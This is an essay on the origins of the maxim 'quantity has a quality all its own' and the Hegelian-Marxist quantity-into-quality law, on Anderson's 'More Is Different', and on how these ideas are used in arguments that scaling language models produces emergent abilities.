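# "Quantity has a quality all its own": the quantity-into-quality law in debates about AI scaling

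## Where do the maxim and the law come from, and what do they say?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence argue that a language model, once it is large enough, gains abilities that smaller ones do not have at all. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text (a token). Its scale refers to the number of adjustable values it has (parameters), the amount of data it is trained on and the amount of computation used to train it (compute). Engineers track its progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen.

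The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made a similar argument in the early nineteenth century, when he held that changes of amount, past a certain point, become changes of kind. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels applied the idea to economics and nature, and it is now best known as their quantity-into-quality law. The English maxim "Quantity has a quality all its own" sounds like a shorter version of the same idea, and people often credit it to Joseph Stalin, who did write about the law. But the maxim and the law seem to have separate origins, and they usually mean different things.

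### The maxim

In *quantity/quality*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Bill Mullins (2021) reported that the earliest printed use of the maxim he had found was a quotation from Ruth Davis in the 9 June 1978 issue of *Science*. The phrase began to spread quickly in 1980. Enough early users credited Lenin that Mullins asked whether anyone knew of a Russian original. Stephen Goranson (2021) replied that he thought Lenin a remote possibility, because so much of his writing has already been translated. Goranson also found a similar phrase in the 1912 English translation of the philosopher Henri Bergson's *Introduction to Metaphysics*, which describes quantity as "quality in a nascent state", but he was unsure whether it was related to the maxim.

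This Davis was very probably Ruth M. Davis, then the Pentagon's Deputy Under Secretary for research and advanced technology. In March 1978 she told a House subcommittee, in her *Statement on the Science and Technology Program* (Davis 1978), that American anti-tank weapons should be able to blunt "a numerically superior force" in a Soviet armoured attack in Europe. A biography attached to her statement of May 1978 lists her as a board member of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. Her office's job was to keep American weapons better than Soviet ones, and the maxim would be a useful reminder there that Soviet tanks might be worse but were very numerous.

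Quotation sites tend to name a different American. Wikiquote's page *Joseph Stalin* places the earliest English use in the US defence industry in 1979, "presumably" with the consultant Thomas A. Callaghan Jr. The *Science* quotation is a year older, so Callaghan can at most have helped spread the phrase, and "presumably" suggests that the attribution was a guess. The page lists the maxim as misattributed to Stalin. It reports no evidence that he said it and notes that it does not appear in English translations of his philosophical works. Another note there suggests that Stalin may have said it before the Second World War, and links to a Russian text without quoting it.

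Stalin certainly published the law, in *Dialectical and Historical Materialism* (1938), where he presented it as part of the official outlook of the Communist Party. Under this law, small, imperceptible changes in quantity build up and changes in quality follow, which Stalin says happen "rapidly and abruptly, taking the form of a leap". He does not claim in that passage that numbers can make up for poor quality. Most likely, the maxim circulated in American defence circles and came to be credited to Lenin and Stalin because its vocabulary sounded Marxist and the debate was about Soviet numbers. An earlier example of the maxim could still turn up and change this account.

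People use the maxim in two senses. Usually they mean a substitution claim, that enough of something can make up for its being inferior. Forty poor tanks, for example, may stop ten good ones. Both sides are still tanks and can be rated for fighting strength, so the only question left is how many poor tanks equal a good one. Others mean a transformation claim, that enough of something becomes different in kind. *QuantityQuality*, an entry on a personal website, takes the maxim this way, and its best example comes from physics. Many particles together have a temperature and a surface tension, which no single particle has.

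The distinction between substitution and transformation also applies to language models. If a large model built by a crude method matches a small one built by a clever method, quantity has substituted for quality. Transformation would require the large model to do something that small ones cannot do. Evidence for substitution is not evidence for transformation, but a speaker can switch between the two claims without noticing because the maxim covers both.

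### Hegel's measure and nodal line

The law has been a transformation claim from the start. In *Science of Logic*, Hegel builds it from a concept he calls "measure". Everything that exists has a size, which is part of what makes it the kind of thing it is, but its size can vary within limits without changing its kind. Put simply, a thing's measure is the range of sizes within which it remains the same kind of thing.

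Hegel then sets many such ranges along a single scale of quantity. As the quantity increases, the thing remains the same kind of thing until, at some point, it becomes, in Hegel's phrase, "a new something", which has its own range, and so on up the scale. Hegel calls this series of turning points the nodal line. The standard example, which Engels copies into *Dialectics of Nature* from another of Hegel's books, is water. It stays liquid as its temperature changes, until it becomes steam at one end or ice at the other.

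Hegel calls the change a leap, by which he means a break in kind. He grants that the amount changes continuously. But he objects to people who think they have explained a change once they have pointed out that it was gradual. Gradualness lets us picture the old thing dwindling, but dwindling only leaves a smaller amount of the same thing and doesn't explain why there is now something else.

Stalin's version of the law is a stronger claim than Hegel's because it adds that the change happens "rapidly and abruptly." A measured change that followed a perfectly smooth curve would count against Stalin's version but not against Hegel's. This makes Hegel's version easier to defend but much harder to test.

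The ancient puzzles of the bald man and the heap, which Hegel cites as early recognitions of the law, illustrate the difficulty. Pulling one hair from a head does not seem to make it bald, and the same can be said of each hair after that, yet the head eventually becomes bald. Hegel locates the mistake in the assumption that an amount too small to matter on its own does not matter at all. Hairs add up, as small expenses do for someone running through a fortune. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because nobody can point to the hair that made the head bald. Hegel describes a definite point at which the kind changes, and baldness has no such point unless somebody sets one.

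### Marx's minimum and Engels's law of nature

Marx applied the law to the question of how much money it takes before money can work as capital. Engels goes through Marx's arithmetic in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), a polemic against the philosopher Eugen Dühring. A labourer works twelve hours a day, eight to produce the value of his own wages and four to produce surplus value for his employer. An employer with two labourers collects eight hours of surplus value a day, which equals one labourer's wages. He can therefore live as well as one of his labourers, with nothing left over.

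Marx does not count this person as a capitalist, since capitalist production aims at increasing wealth and not just at getting by. Suppose the employer wants to live twice as well as a labourer and to put half of the surplus back into the business. He then needs sixteen hours' worth to live on and sixteen to reinvest, thirty-two in all, which takes eight labourers and four times the original outlay. Below some such minimum, Marx concludes, a sum of money cannot become capital, and the minimum varies with the industry and the period. Marx adds that this bears out Hegel's law that changes of amount "beyond a certain point pass into qualitative differences". (The physicist Philip Anderson later cited Marx for the idea in "More Is Different".)

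In this example, the surplus grows by four hours with each labourer hired, with no jump at the eighth. The threshold is eight because of the standard of living Marx assumes for a capitalist. If the capitalist lived three times as well as a labourer, it would be twelve. The distinction still matters, since an employer who can reinvest has a different future from one who cannot. But the threshold comes from a steady increase and a definition of a capitalist, so anyone who claims that money changes its nature at eight labourers has to defend that definition.

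Dühring found it comical that Marx should rely on a "confused, hazy Hegelian notion" to claim that a sum of money turns into capital merely by growing. Engels replied that Dühring had the argument backwards. Marx worked out the minimum sum that counts as capital from wages and working hours, and only afterwards remarked that the result agreed with Hegel's law, whereas Dühring had him deducing the minimum from the law.

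I think Engels is right on this point, but if the facts need separate proof in every case, the law supplies none of that proof. Someone who argues that larger language models must gain new abilities because quantity turns into quality is using the law in just the way Engels denied Marx had used it.

Engels nonetheless wanted a general law of nature, and in *Dialectics of Nature* he worded it for scientists. He wrote that changes of kind can only occur by adding or taking away matter or motion (by which he meant energy), in a manner "exactly fixed for each individual case". Marx's claim was that adding enough of something changes its kind. Engels's wording means only that no change of kind happens without some change of amount, which could be true even if people piled up matter forever and never got anything new. Engels uses most of his examples, though, to support Marx's bolder version.

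Even the cautious wording is less secure than it looks. Two substances have the formula C₄H₁₀, with the same atoms in the same numbers but joined differently. Engels knew this and counted it in the law's favour, because a second arrangement is possible only once a molecule has enough atoms. That is true, but it gives quantity a smaller role, since the arrangement of the atoms determines which of the two substances they form.

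### Three types of example

Engels gives many examples from physics, chemistry and war and treats them as one phenomenon. They fall into at least three types, according to what happens as the amount grows, though Engels does not make this distinction himself.

Under normal pressure, water stays liquid as it warms degree by degree, then abruptly boils at 100 °C, just as it freezes at 0 °C when cooled. Two observers with different instruments and interests would find these natural thresholds at the same temperatures, where the density jumps. Engels goes further and describes most physical constants, such as melting and boiling points, as names for nodal points. But his list also includes a different kind of threshold, the minimum current that makes the platinum wire in an electric lamp glow. A wire gives off radiation at every temperature, and the amount increases with no sudden step as the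 wire gets hotter, so the minimum current marks the point at which a human eye begins to notice the radiation.

The fatty acids change steadily along their chemical series, with each member having one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the one before it. Engels lists the boiling points of the first five, and the table adds the state of each acid at two temperatures.

| Acid | Carbon atoms | Boiling point | At 110 °C | At 150 °C |
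|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formic | 1 | 100 °C | gas | gas |
| Acetic | 2 | 118 °C | liquid | gas |
| Propionic | 3 | 140 °C | liquid | gas |
| Butyric | 4 | 162 °C | liquid | liquid |
| Valerianic | 5 | 175 °C | liquid | liquid |

The boiling points rise by 18, 22, 22 and 13 degrees, and no step stands out. Engels treats each acid as a qualitatively different body, which is reasonable as chemistry. But Hegel's "measure" requires a range over which the amount grows while the kind stays the same, and on Engels's account every addition changes the kind. Sorting the acids into gases and liquids does produce a sharp division, but its position depends on the temperature chosen, even though the boiling points stay the same. At 150 °C it falls between propionic and butyric acid, and at 110 °C between formic and acetic.

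Engels quotes Napoleon on how the advantage passed from the Mamelukes to the French cavalry as the forces grew larger. The French rode badly but had discipline, while the Mamelukes were the best riders of their time in single combat but had none. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and a hundred of each were evenly matched. Three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes, and a thousand Frenchmen always beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes.

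Engels argues that discipline, in the form of closed ranks and planned manoeuvres, takes effect only above a certain number of men. Riding skill helps even a man fighting alone. Both advantages could grow quite smoothly with numbers, but if discipline grows faster, it will eventually outweigh skill, at about a hundred men a side on Napoleon's figures. The winner changes suddenly at that point, even if nothing else does. Napoleon's figures are a general's rules of thumb, much too round to use as data, but the mechanism is believable.

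The example also fits the maxim's usual sense badly, because greater numbers did not make up for poor riding. Three Frenchmen lost to two Mamelukes, yet a thousand Frenchmen beat fifteen hundred, because a large body can have a kind of organisation that three men cannot. Engels finds the same thing in Marx's account of factory workers, whose cooperation creates a "new power" different from the sum of their separate efforts.

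A language model's test scores could in principle follow any of these patterns as scale grows. A sudden rise on a chart does not show which one, because steady improvement measured against a pass mark can look the same as an abrupt change like water boiling.

### Is the law trivial?

In *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels predicted that the people who had dismissed the law as mysticism would now call it "self-evident, trivial, and commonplace". He replied that stating a general law of nature, society and thought for the first time is a historic act, however obvious the law may look afterwards. He also compared scientists who had relied on the law for years without knowing it to Monsieur Jourdain, the Molière character who learns that he has been speaking prose all his life.

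Engels concedes more with this joke than he seems to have intended. Jourdain spoke good prose before anyone told him what it was. If chemists can do all their chemistry without the law, knowing it adds nothing to their results, which is roughly what the critics meant by calling it trivial.

A harder objection is that no one can use the law alone to predict where a threshold lies. Engels describes the turning point as exactly fixed in each case, but it has to be found by experiment. No one could derive water's boiling point of 100 °C from Hegel, or Marx's figure of eight labourers without his assumptions about wages. This also makes the law very hard to refute. When an increase produces nothing new, a defender can always reply that the amount has not yet reached the turning point, however large the increase.

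Engels's best reply is a successful prediction. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight, saw that their properties recurred in a regular pattern, and found gaps where elements seemed to be missing. He predicted the general chemical properties of the element missing just after aluminium in its series, along with its approximate atomic weight, specific weight and atomic volume. A few years later Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which matched the prediction with only slight discrepancies. Engels credits the prediction to Mendeleev's "unconscious" use of Hegel's law, and ranks it with Leverrier's calculation of the orbit of Neptune before anyone had seen the planet.

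Mendeleev's feat shows that differences of kind can follow from differences of amount closely enough for a chemist to forecast them, which counts against the view that the law is mere mysticism. It is much weaker evidence that the law itself can be used to make forecasts. Mendeleev relied on a detailed pattern among the known elements, and he could not have worked out from "quantity becomes quality" which properties to expect in the gap. Engels's other example of prediction works the same way. He notes that chemists can estimate the boiling point of the next unknown member of a series from the members they know. Someone who knew the boiling points of the first four fatty acids and added another 22 degrees to the last would guess 184 °C for the fifth, nine degrees above the figure Engels gives.

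Both predictions succeed because the pattern among the known cases also holds for the unknown one. Mendeleev's prediction is therefore an awkward precedent for the abilities that AI researchers call emergent, which are supposed to be those that extrapolation from smaller models fails to predict.

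## What did Philip Anderson mean by "More Is Different", and does it apply to neural networks?

Researchers who write about emergent abilities often cite the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that large collections of particles have properties nobody would expect from studying a few. *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025), a biographical memoir, points out that the word "emergence" never appears in the essay, although people who study emergence in fields from biology to economics now treat it as a founding text.

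### Reduction without reconstruction

Anderson was objecting to a ranking of the sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which uses known laws to explain everything else. Anderson had heard a leader in materials science cite this division at a meeting on fundamental problems in the field and urge the participants to accept that there were few or none.

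Anderson fully accepts reductionism in the sense that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws. But he rejects what he calls the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who had those laws could rebuild the universe from them. He puts the sciences in a rough order, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to the social sciences. The things each science studies obey the laws of the one before it, but he thinks each science still needs new concepts that take as much creativity to find as the earlier ones did, so he doesn't consider psychology to be applied biology.

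### Broken symmetry

Anderson's mechanism is broken symmetry, which he introduces with ammonia. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the molecule has a negative end and a positive end, or an electric dipole. Anderson found this strange as a student because he was learning that nothing in a stationary state (one that does not change with time) can have a dipole. The laws governing the molecule are the same for a shape and its mirror image, and a stationary state must share that symmetry.

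The nitrogen in ammonia passes through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 3×10¹⁰ times a second. The stationary state is therefore an equal mixture of the two pyramids, rather than either one alone, and their dipoles cancel.

Anderson then moves to heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide (PH₃) is twice as heavy as ammonia and, he says, flips at a tenth of the rate. No one has measured phosphorus trifluoride (PF₃) flipping, though in theory it eventually would. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and living things make only one of its two mirror forms. Anderson says the symmetry laws are "not repealed, but broken". They still favour neither form, and a chemist who makes sugar from scratch gets equal numbers of both, but the symmetry no longer helps anyone describe a single sugar molecule.

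Anderson's figure for hydrogen phosphide is far too high. Flipping splits a molecule's energy levels into close pairs, and the gap within each pair is proportional to the flipping rate. Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko (2016), in *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule*, report that experimenters had looked for this gap in hydrogen phosphide for more than 80 years without finding it. They calculate that in the molecule's lowest state it is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹, a unit spectroscopists use for energy. For ammonia it is about 0.8 cm⁻¹, according to McKenzie's (2025) review *Emergence*. Hydrogen phosphide therefore flips about three times a second at most, while Anderson's figure implies three billion. The main reason is that the energy barrier between its two forms is about seven times as high as ammonia's, and tunnelling slows roughly exponentially as a barrier gets higher or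 wider.

The correction strengthens one part of Anderson's case, since a modest change to a molecule changes its behaviour even more than he thought. But ammonia, hydrogen phosphide and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms. Up to that point in the series, the atoms get heavier and the barriers change, but there aren't more atoms. The symmetry also doesn't break at any particular molecule. A molecule counts as fixed in one form once it flips too slowly to matter to the people studying it, so this threshold is more like the glow of Engels's lamp wire than the boiling of water.

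Symmetry is broken much more firmly in crystals. In some of them, every repeating unit has a dipole pointing the same way. The reversed crystal would have the same energy, but the crystal is so large that it won't reverse by itself, even in the age of the universe. An ordinary crystal breaks a symmetry too, because the laws of physics are the same at every point in space, while the atoms sit only at some points. The atoms have lower energy when they keep their places relative to one another, so a push on one side moves the whole body. This explains the rigidity of solids, a property that a single atom doesn't have.

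Superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance, are Anderson's most spectacular case. The symmetry they break is very hard to picture. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

### Why transitions are sharp only at infinity

Anderson says that matter undergoes "mathematically sharp" transitions only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A toy example shows why. Suppose that N tiny magnets always point the same way as one another, all up or all down, and that a weak magnetic field favours up. Heat flips the whole group now and then. Its average magnetisation, as a fraction of the maximum, is

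tanh(Nx),

where x is the energy of one magnet in the field divided by the thermal energy. If x is 0.01, ten magnets average 0.10, a hundred average 0.76 and a thousand average almost exactly 1. If the field points down instead, the averages are the same with a minus sign.

As the field passes through zero, then, the average changes from down to up, and the change gets steeper as N grows. The curve is smooth for every finite N and becomes a vertical jump only when N is infinite. The average behaviour of any finite set of such magnets is also smooth. Physicists calculate it by adding up a finite number of terms that vary smoothly with temperature and field, and such a sum cannot jump.

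No real body is infinite, but a finite one can approximate behaviour that strictly exists only in the infinite limit. Anderson's example is the atomic nucleus. Ten particles do not strictly have a shape, but some nuclei give off radiation so much like that of a rotating football that physicists recognise the shape anyway. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, gives other examples in which one can deduce the new behaviour by taking the infinite limit, and a weaker but still vivid form of it appears before the limit. Neither a finite neural network nor a kettle of water can have a perfectly sharp transition, so the lack of one is not by itself a reason to reject the comparison.

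The sharpness of a change is also a poor guide to whether something new has appeared. Water's density jumps when it boils, but at high enough pressure and temperature water can go from liquid to gas without a jump, so McKenzie counts the two as different only in degree. This weakens Engels's standard example, water turning to steam. Freezing is a better example, because ice breaks a symmetry that liquid water has. McKenzie also lists glasses among the systems that become something new without a jump.

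### Anderson and Engels on prediction

Anderson ends with what he calls two examples from economics. The first is Marx's claim that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. The second, which he thinks sums it up better, is an exchange from 1920s Paris in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway answers, "Yes, they have more money." Anderson seems to mean that having more is what makes the rich different, though it is easy to hear Hemingway's reply as a put-down, meaning that the rich are like everyone else except for their money. The exchange is a joke on either reading, and Anderson's physics does not depend on Marx.

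Anderson and Engels emphasise opposite things about prediction. Engels credited the law with Mendeleev's forecast of a missing element. Anderson stresses how little anyone can forecast, and describes the relation between a system and its parts as "intellectually a one-way street". Taking a system apart can teach a great deal, but building it up from its parts in theory is "all but impossible".

They mean different kinds of prediction, though. Mendeleev extended a pattern from known elements to an unknown one, while Anderson mostly discusses deriving a whole from the laws of its parts. Someone can do the first well without being able to do the second. Forecasting a large language model from smaller ones looks more like Mendeleev's problem. But Anderson also says that large aggregates are not to be understood by "simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and AI researchers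 can reasonably borrow that sentence.

In *Engels's Emergentist Dialectics*, Kangal (2020) reads Engels as an emergentist, someone who thinks each level of organisation in nature has its own properties and laws. He quotes the historian Zbigniew Jordan, who says Engels considered the laws of a new level "absolutely unpredictable" from those of the levels below. That would make Engels's view more extreme than Anderson's.

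The passages that Kangal quotes from Engels give no support to "absolutely". Engels was certain that scientists would one day "reduce" thought to molecular and chemical motion in the brain, and then asked whether that would exhaust what thought is. He also wrote that if chemists made the basic protein of living things, they would have completely proved the transition from chemistry to life. These passages do not quite refute Jordan, because making a thing is not the same as predicting it. Kangal's own summary is milder, and Anderson could have agreed with it. Kangal says Engels believed that people can trace a higher level back to the lower one it grew out of, but cannot explain it by the lower level alone.

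"Absolutely unpredictable" is a poor general rule in physics too. Experimenters discovered most new states of matter by surprise, but McKenzie lists several that theorists predicted first, usually from simplified models. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape. Nobody in McKenzie's account does exactly that, but he reports that Lang and colleagues derived the triangular shape of a three-atom molecule from the full quantum equations without assuming any shape.

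Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) proved one strong result on the other side in *More Really is Different*. They showed that many large-scale properties of the infinite Ising lattice, an endless grid of magnets that each point up or down, cannot in general be derived from a description of its parts. But the proof concerns an infinite grid. A finite grid has a finite number of arrangements, so a powerful enough computer could in principle check them all.

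Anderson does not say clearly whether he means impossible in principle or only in practice. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) points out that Anderson repeatedly accepts reductionism and then argues well that it does not work. For a finite neural network, "unpredictable" has to mean unpredictable in practice, because anyone with enough computing power can train the network and see what it does.

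### Do neural networks qualify?

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Anderson's thesis "legitimizes the expectation" that large neural networks may reorganise abruptly, in ways that nobody could predict from single neurons. Anderson was more careful, warning that there may be "no useful parallel" between how complexity appears in simple physics and chemistry and how it appears in truly complex biological and cultural systems. A network trained on an enormous amount of human writing seems closer to a cultural system. His essay is therefore only weak evidence that such reorganisations will happen, though it gives good reason to look for them.

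At least one kind of neural network has a transition in the physicist's sense. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of simple on–off neurons that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections and can recall a whole pattern from a damaged copy. It is essentially an Ising model, and Hopfield drew on Anderson's work on disordered magnets. As McKenzie explains, physicists have calculated that such a network recalls its patterns reliably up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or about 140 patterns for a thousand neurons. Beyond that, its output bears no relation to what it stored. But the transition depends on the ratio of patterns to neurons, so a network with twice as many of both stores twice as much and stays in the same phase.

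Physicists usually identify a phase by an order parameter, a quantity, such as the magnetisation of a magnet, that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. McKenzie notes that researchers are still struggling to agree on measures that would show clear jumps in language models.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell set a different test, which does not require a jump. They take "different" in Anderson's title to mean that a new and simpler description has become possible. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from a few bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of any molecule. Likewise, anyone who claims emergence in a language model should identify a small number of internal variables that predict what the model does without reference to its billions of parameters. Anderson never states such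 a test, but it is a fair way to make his idea checkable.

They also divide emergence into two types. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts produce something complicated, as when oxygen and silicon atoms form a quartz crystal that turns pressure into voltage. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a complicated environment, as in brains and economies. Language models belong to the second type, since training adjusts every parameter to fit human text.

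A language model's new ability may come from its training text and owe little to any reorganisation inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a computer program that fails until someone adds the last loop and then works perfectly. The improvement is sudden but not emergent. They also point out that temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines a vast body of text with a vast number of interacting parameters.

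Krakauer and colleagues accept that learning from an environment does not by itself rule out emergence, because that would rule out brains too. They conclude that test scores are not enough and that researchers have to look inside the network. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They have doubts even about this case, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they consider the evidence that the network uses it to predict moves weak. Nobody had to make OthelloGPT bigger to get this result, so if this is emergence, it did not come from adding "more".

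### Kanter's reversal

In *More is different in AI*, Ido Kanter (2026), a physicist at Bar-Ilan University, argues that Anderson's slogan fits AI better than it fits physics. Kanter asks how much a few parts of a system reveal about the whole. In an ordinary magnet, one atom shows which way the magnet points, so looking at more atoms adds nothing. In a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms freeze in a disordered pattern, looking at one atom or many doesn't reveal the state of the whole. Kanter calls both cases "more is the same". In a trained network, by contrast, a single node already carries some information about the task, and several nodes together carry more.

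In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), including Kanter, measured this in BERT-6, a small network that fills in hidden tokens. The language models discussed so far predict the next token instead. BERT-6's last block has 12 components called attention heads, each with 64 output nodes. The researchers trained the network on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, then trained a final layer to guess the hidden token from all 768 nodes. They then silenced most of the nodes and counted the tokens that the remaining nodes could still guess correctly at least once.

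| Heads left on | Tokens recognised | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

Two heads recognise more than twice as many tokens as one. Tested one at a time, the 12 heads recognise 13,243 different tokens between them, so together they recognise about 10,000 that no head recognises alone. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the whole exceeds the sum of its parts. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers fitted the final layer to all 768 nodes and did not refit it after silencing most of them. A single head might recognise more tokens with a final layer fitted to it.

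A single node recognises about four tokens, with an average accuracy of 0.405, compared with 0.27 for guessing among them. However, it outputs one of those few tokens for almost any input, and only about 3% of these outputs are correct. Average accuracy falls at first as nodes are added, because there are more tokens to confuse. It starts to rise after about 12 nodes, when the gains from cooperation outweigh the confusion. Two gradual trends are enough to produce this turning point, as in the example of Napoleon's cavalry.

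The symmetry breaks when the heads, which start out interchangeable, specialize in different tokens without anyone assigning them. Small random differences at the start decide which head learns what. If all the heads in a layer started out identical and training involved no randomness, they would stay identical and the network would learn almost nothing. The specialization resembles a crystal settling into one of several equally good states, but it happens in a finite network and without a sharp transition.

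Kanter's result does not contradict Anderson, because the two mean different things by "different". Anderson means that a large system has new properties, such as rigidity, which a magnet can have even if one atom is enough to show which way the magnet points. Kanter means that an observer learns something new about the whole from each additional part. Bar-Ilan University's *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) presents the finding as evidence that AI is powerful because its parts specialise and cooperate, and not only because it is big. The measurements support the claim about cooperation, at least for one small network. They provide little evidence about size, because Rosner and colleagues switched parts of a single trained network on and off and did not train a larger one for comparison.

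## How is the idea used to argue that scale gives AI new abilities?

People who expect larger language models to gain new abilities usually argue in three steps. A model's loss falls smoothly as its scale grows. To reach a lower loss, the model has to capture more of the world behind the text, such as facts, arithmetic and people's motives. Eventually it captures enough to do things that smaller models cannot do at all. Researchers have measured the fall in loss closely, but those measurements do not establish the last step, which is the only transformation claim of the three.

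### How loss falls

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web. As long as a network had plenty of data and training time, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. This is a power law, which means that every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor. Here the factor is 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so a network with twice as many parameters has a loss about 5% lower.

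The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. By the formula, a network with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%. With a billion parameters, the loss is 2.38 and the probability about 9%. The loss falls even more slowly with compute. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The curve has no point that fits Hegel's description of a node.

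*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that this regularity has no settled explanation. It also cannot continue forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the loss and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can vary between settings.

Advice on how to use compute has also changed. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into bigger models. By their formula, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that large models built this way were trained on too little data. They calculated that the compute used for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, would have been better used on a model a quarter of the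 size trained on four times as many tokens. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of scale.

### Compute in place of clever design

The best-known argument for relying on scale comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

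In each of these cases the crude method and the clever one do the same job, so they can be compared by games won or words recognised. Kaplan and colleagues found something similar in neural networks. The total number of parameters affected the loss much more than their arrangement did, so a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Sutton recommends search and learning because they keep improving as computation grows, and it took a lot of ingenuity to find versions that do. He does not claim that any crude method will win on a big enough computer. A reader can accept everything he says about chess and still doubt that a larger language model will do anything new.

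Explicit uses of the maxim in this debate seem to be rare, and the two clearest differ in sense. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) write that in the experience of machine-learning engineers "the quantity of compute has a quality of its own". They mean that the choice of architecture often makes no difference if the compute budget is right, which is a claim about substitution. *The Alchemy of Scale Transformation*, an article in the computing newsletter The Chip Letter, rephrases the maxim as a claim about transformation, that changing the scale of something changes its nature. But when the article turns to language models, it supports the importance of scale by quoting Sutton, a switch from transformation to substitution that the maxim makes easy.

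### From lower loss to new abilities

The claim that scale gives AI new abilities became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) called this ability "qualitatively distinct" from knowing more facts. He counted it among the "blessings of scale", improvements that simple networks gain when they become very large, though many researchers had expected such improvements to require complicated designs.

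Branwen traces a model's progress through training. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits of information to correct each guess. Learning which letters are common cuts this to about 5 bits, and learning words cuts it to 3 or 4. Its sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. People need about 0.7. Branwen argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still doesn't understand, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak.

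These failures barely affect the loss. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence of about 70 characters about a woman named Janelle. Guessing at random adds one bit to the total loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character, but a reader would notice a wrong guess immediately. A smooth loss curve can therefore hide large differences in what models can do, which also means it can't be used to predict which ability will come next. Branwen knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

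Branwen also suggested how a real change of kind could accompany a smooth curve. A small network might do best by memorising sums. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit ones, so memorising becomes impractical as the training text gets more varied. At some point a general method for adding would take up less room than the list of sums and predict better, so the network would switch to it. The larger network would then differ in kind, because it would add by a different method. This was a conjecture in 2020, and Branwen had not looked inside GPT-3 to check it.

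He probably overstated how far the loss fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated the first figure with base-2 logarithms, while the second appears to use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, and the fall is only about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, since a smaller fall in loss came with the same new abilities, but it also makes the link between loss and ability harder to interpret.

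The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt borrowed Anderson's title in 2022 and drew a lesson for AI safety. Most people in his field forecast by extending trends. Steinhardt argued that this method undermines itself, because one trend is that qualitative surprises are becoming more frequent. He thought researchers should also use thought experiments and other philosophical tools to anticipate risks that current systems do not show.

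Some of Steinhardt's examples fit the idea better than others. Cheap storage helped machine learning replace older approaches in the 1980s and 1990s, but that happened because engineers changed their method once they could afford to, not because a system changed as it grew. A better example is "grokking". After 1,000 steps, small networks trained on certain mathematical puzzles got every training example right but almost every new example wrong. They began to get new ones right only after about 100,000 steps. Steinhardt acknowledged that his list was probably biased towards recent and striking cases. It has only four main examples, so it gives a reason to expect surprises but can hardly show how often they happen.

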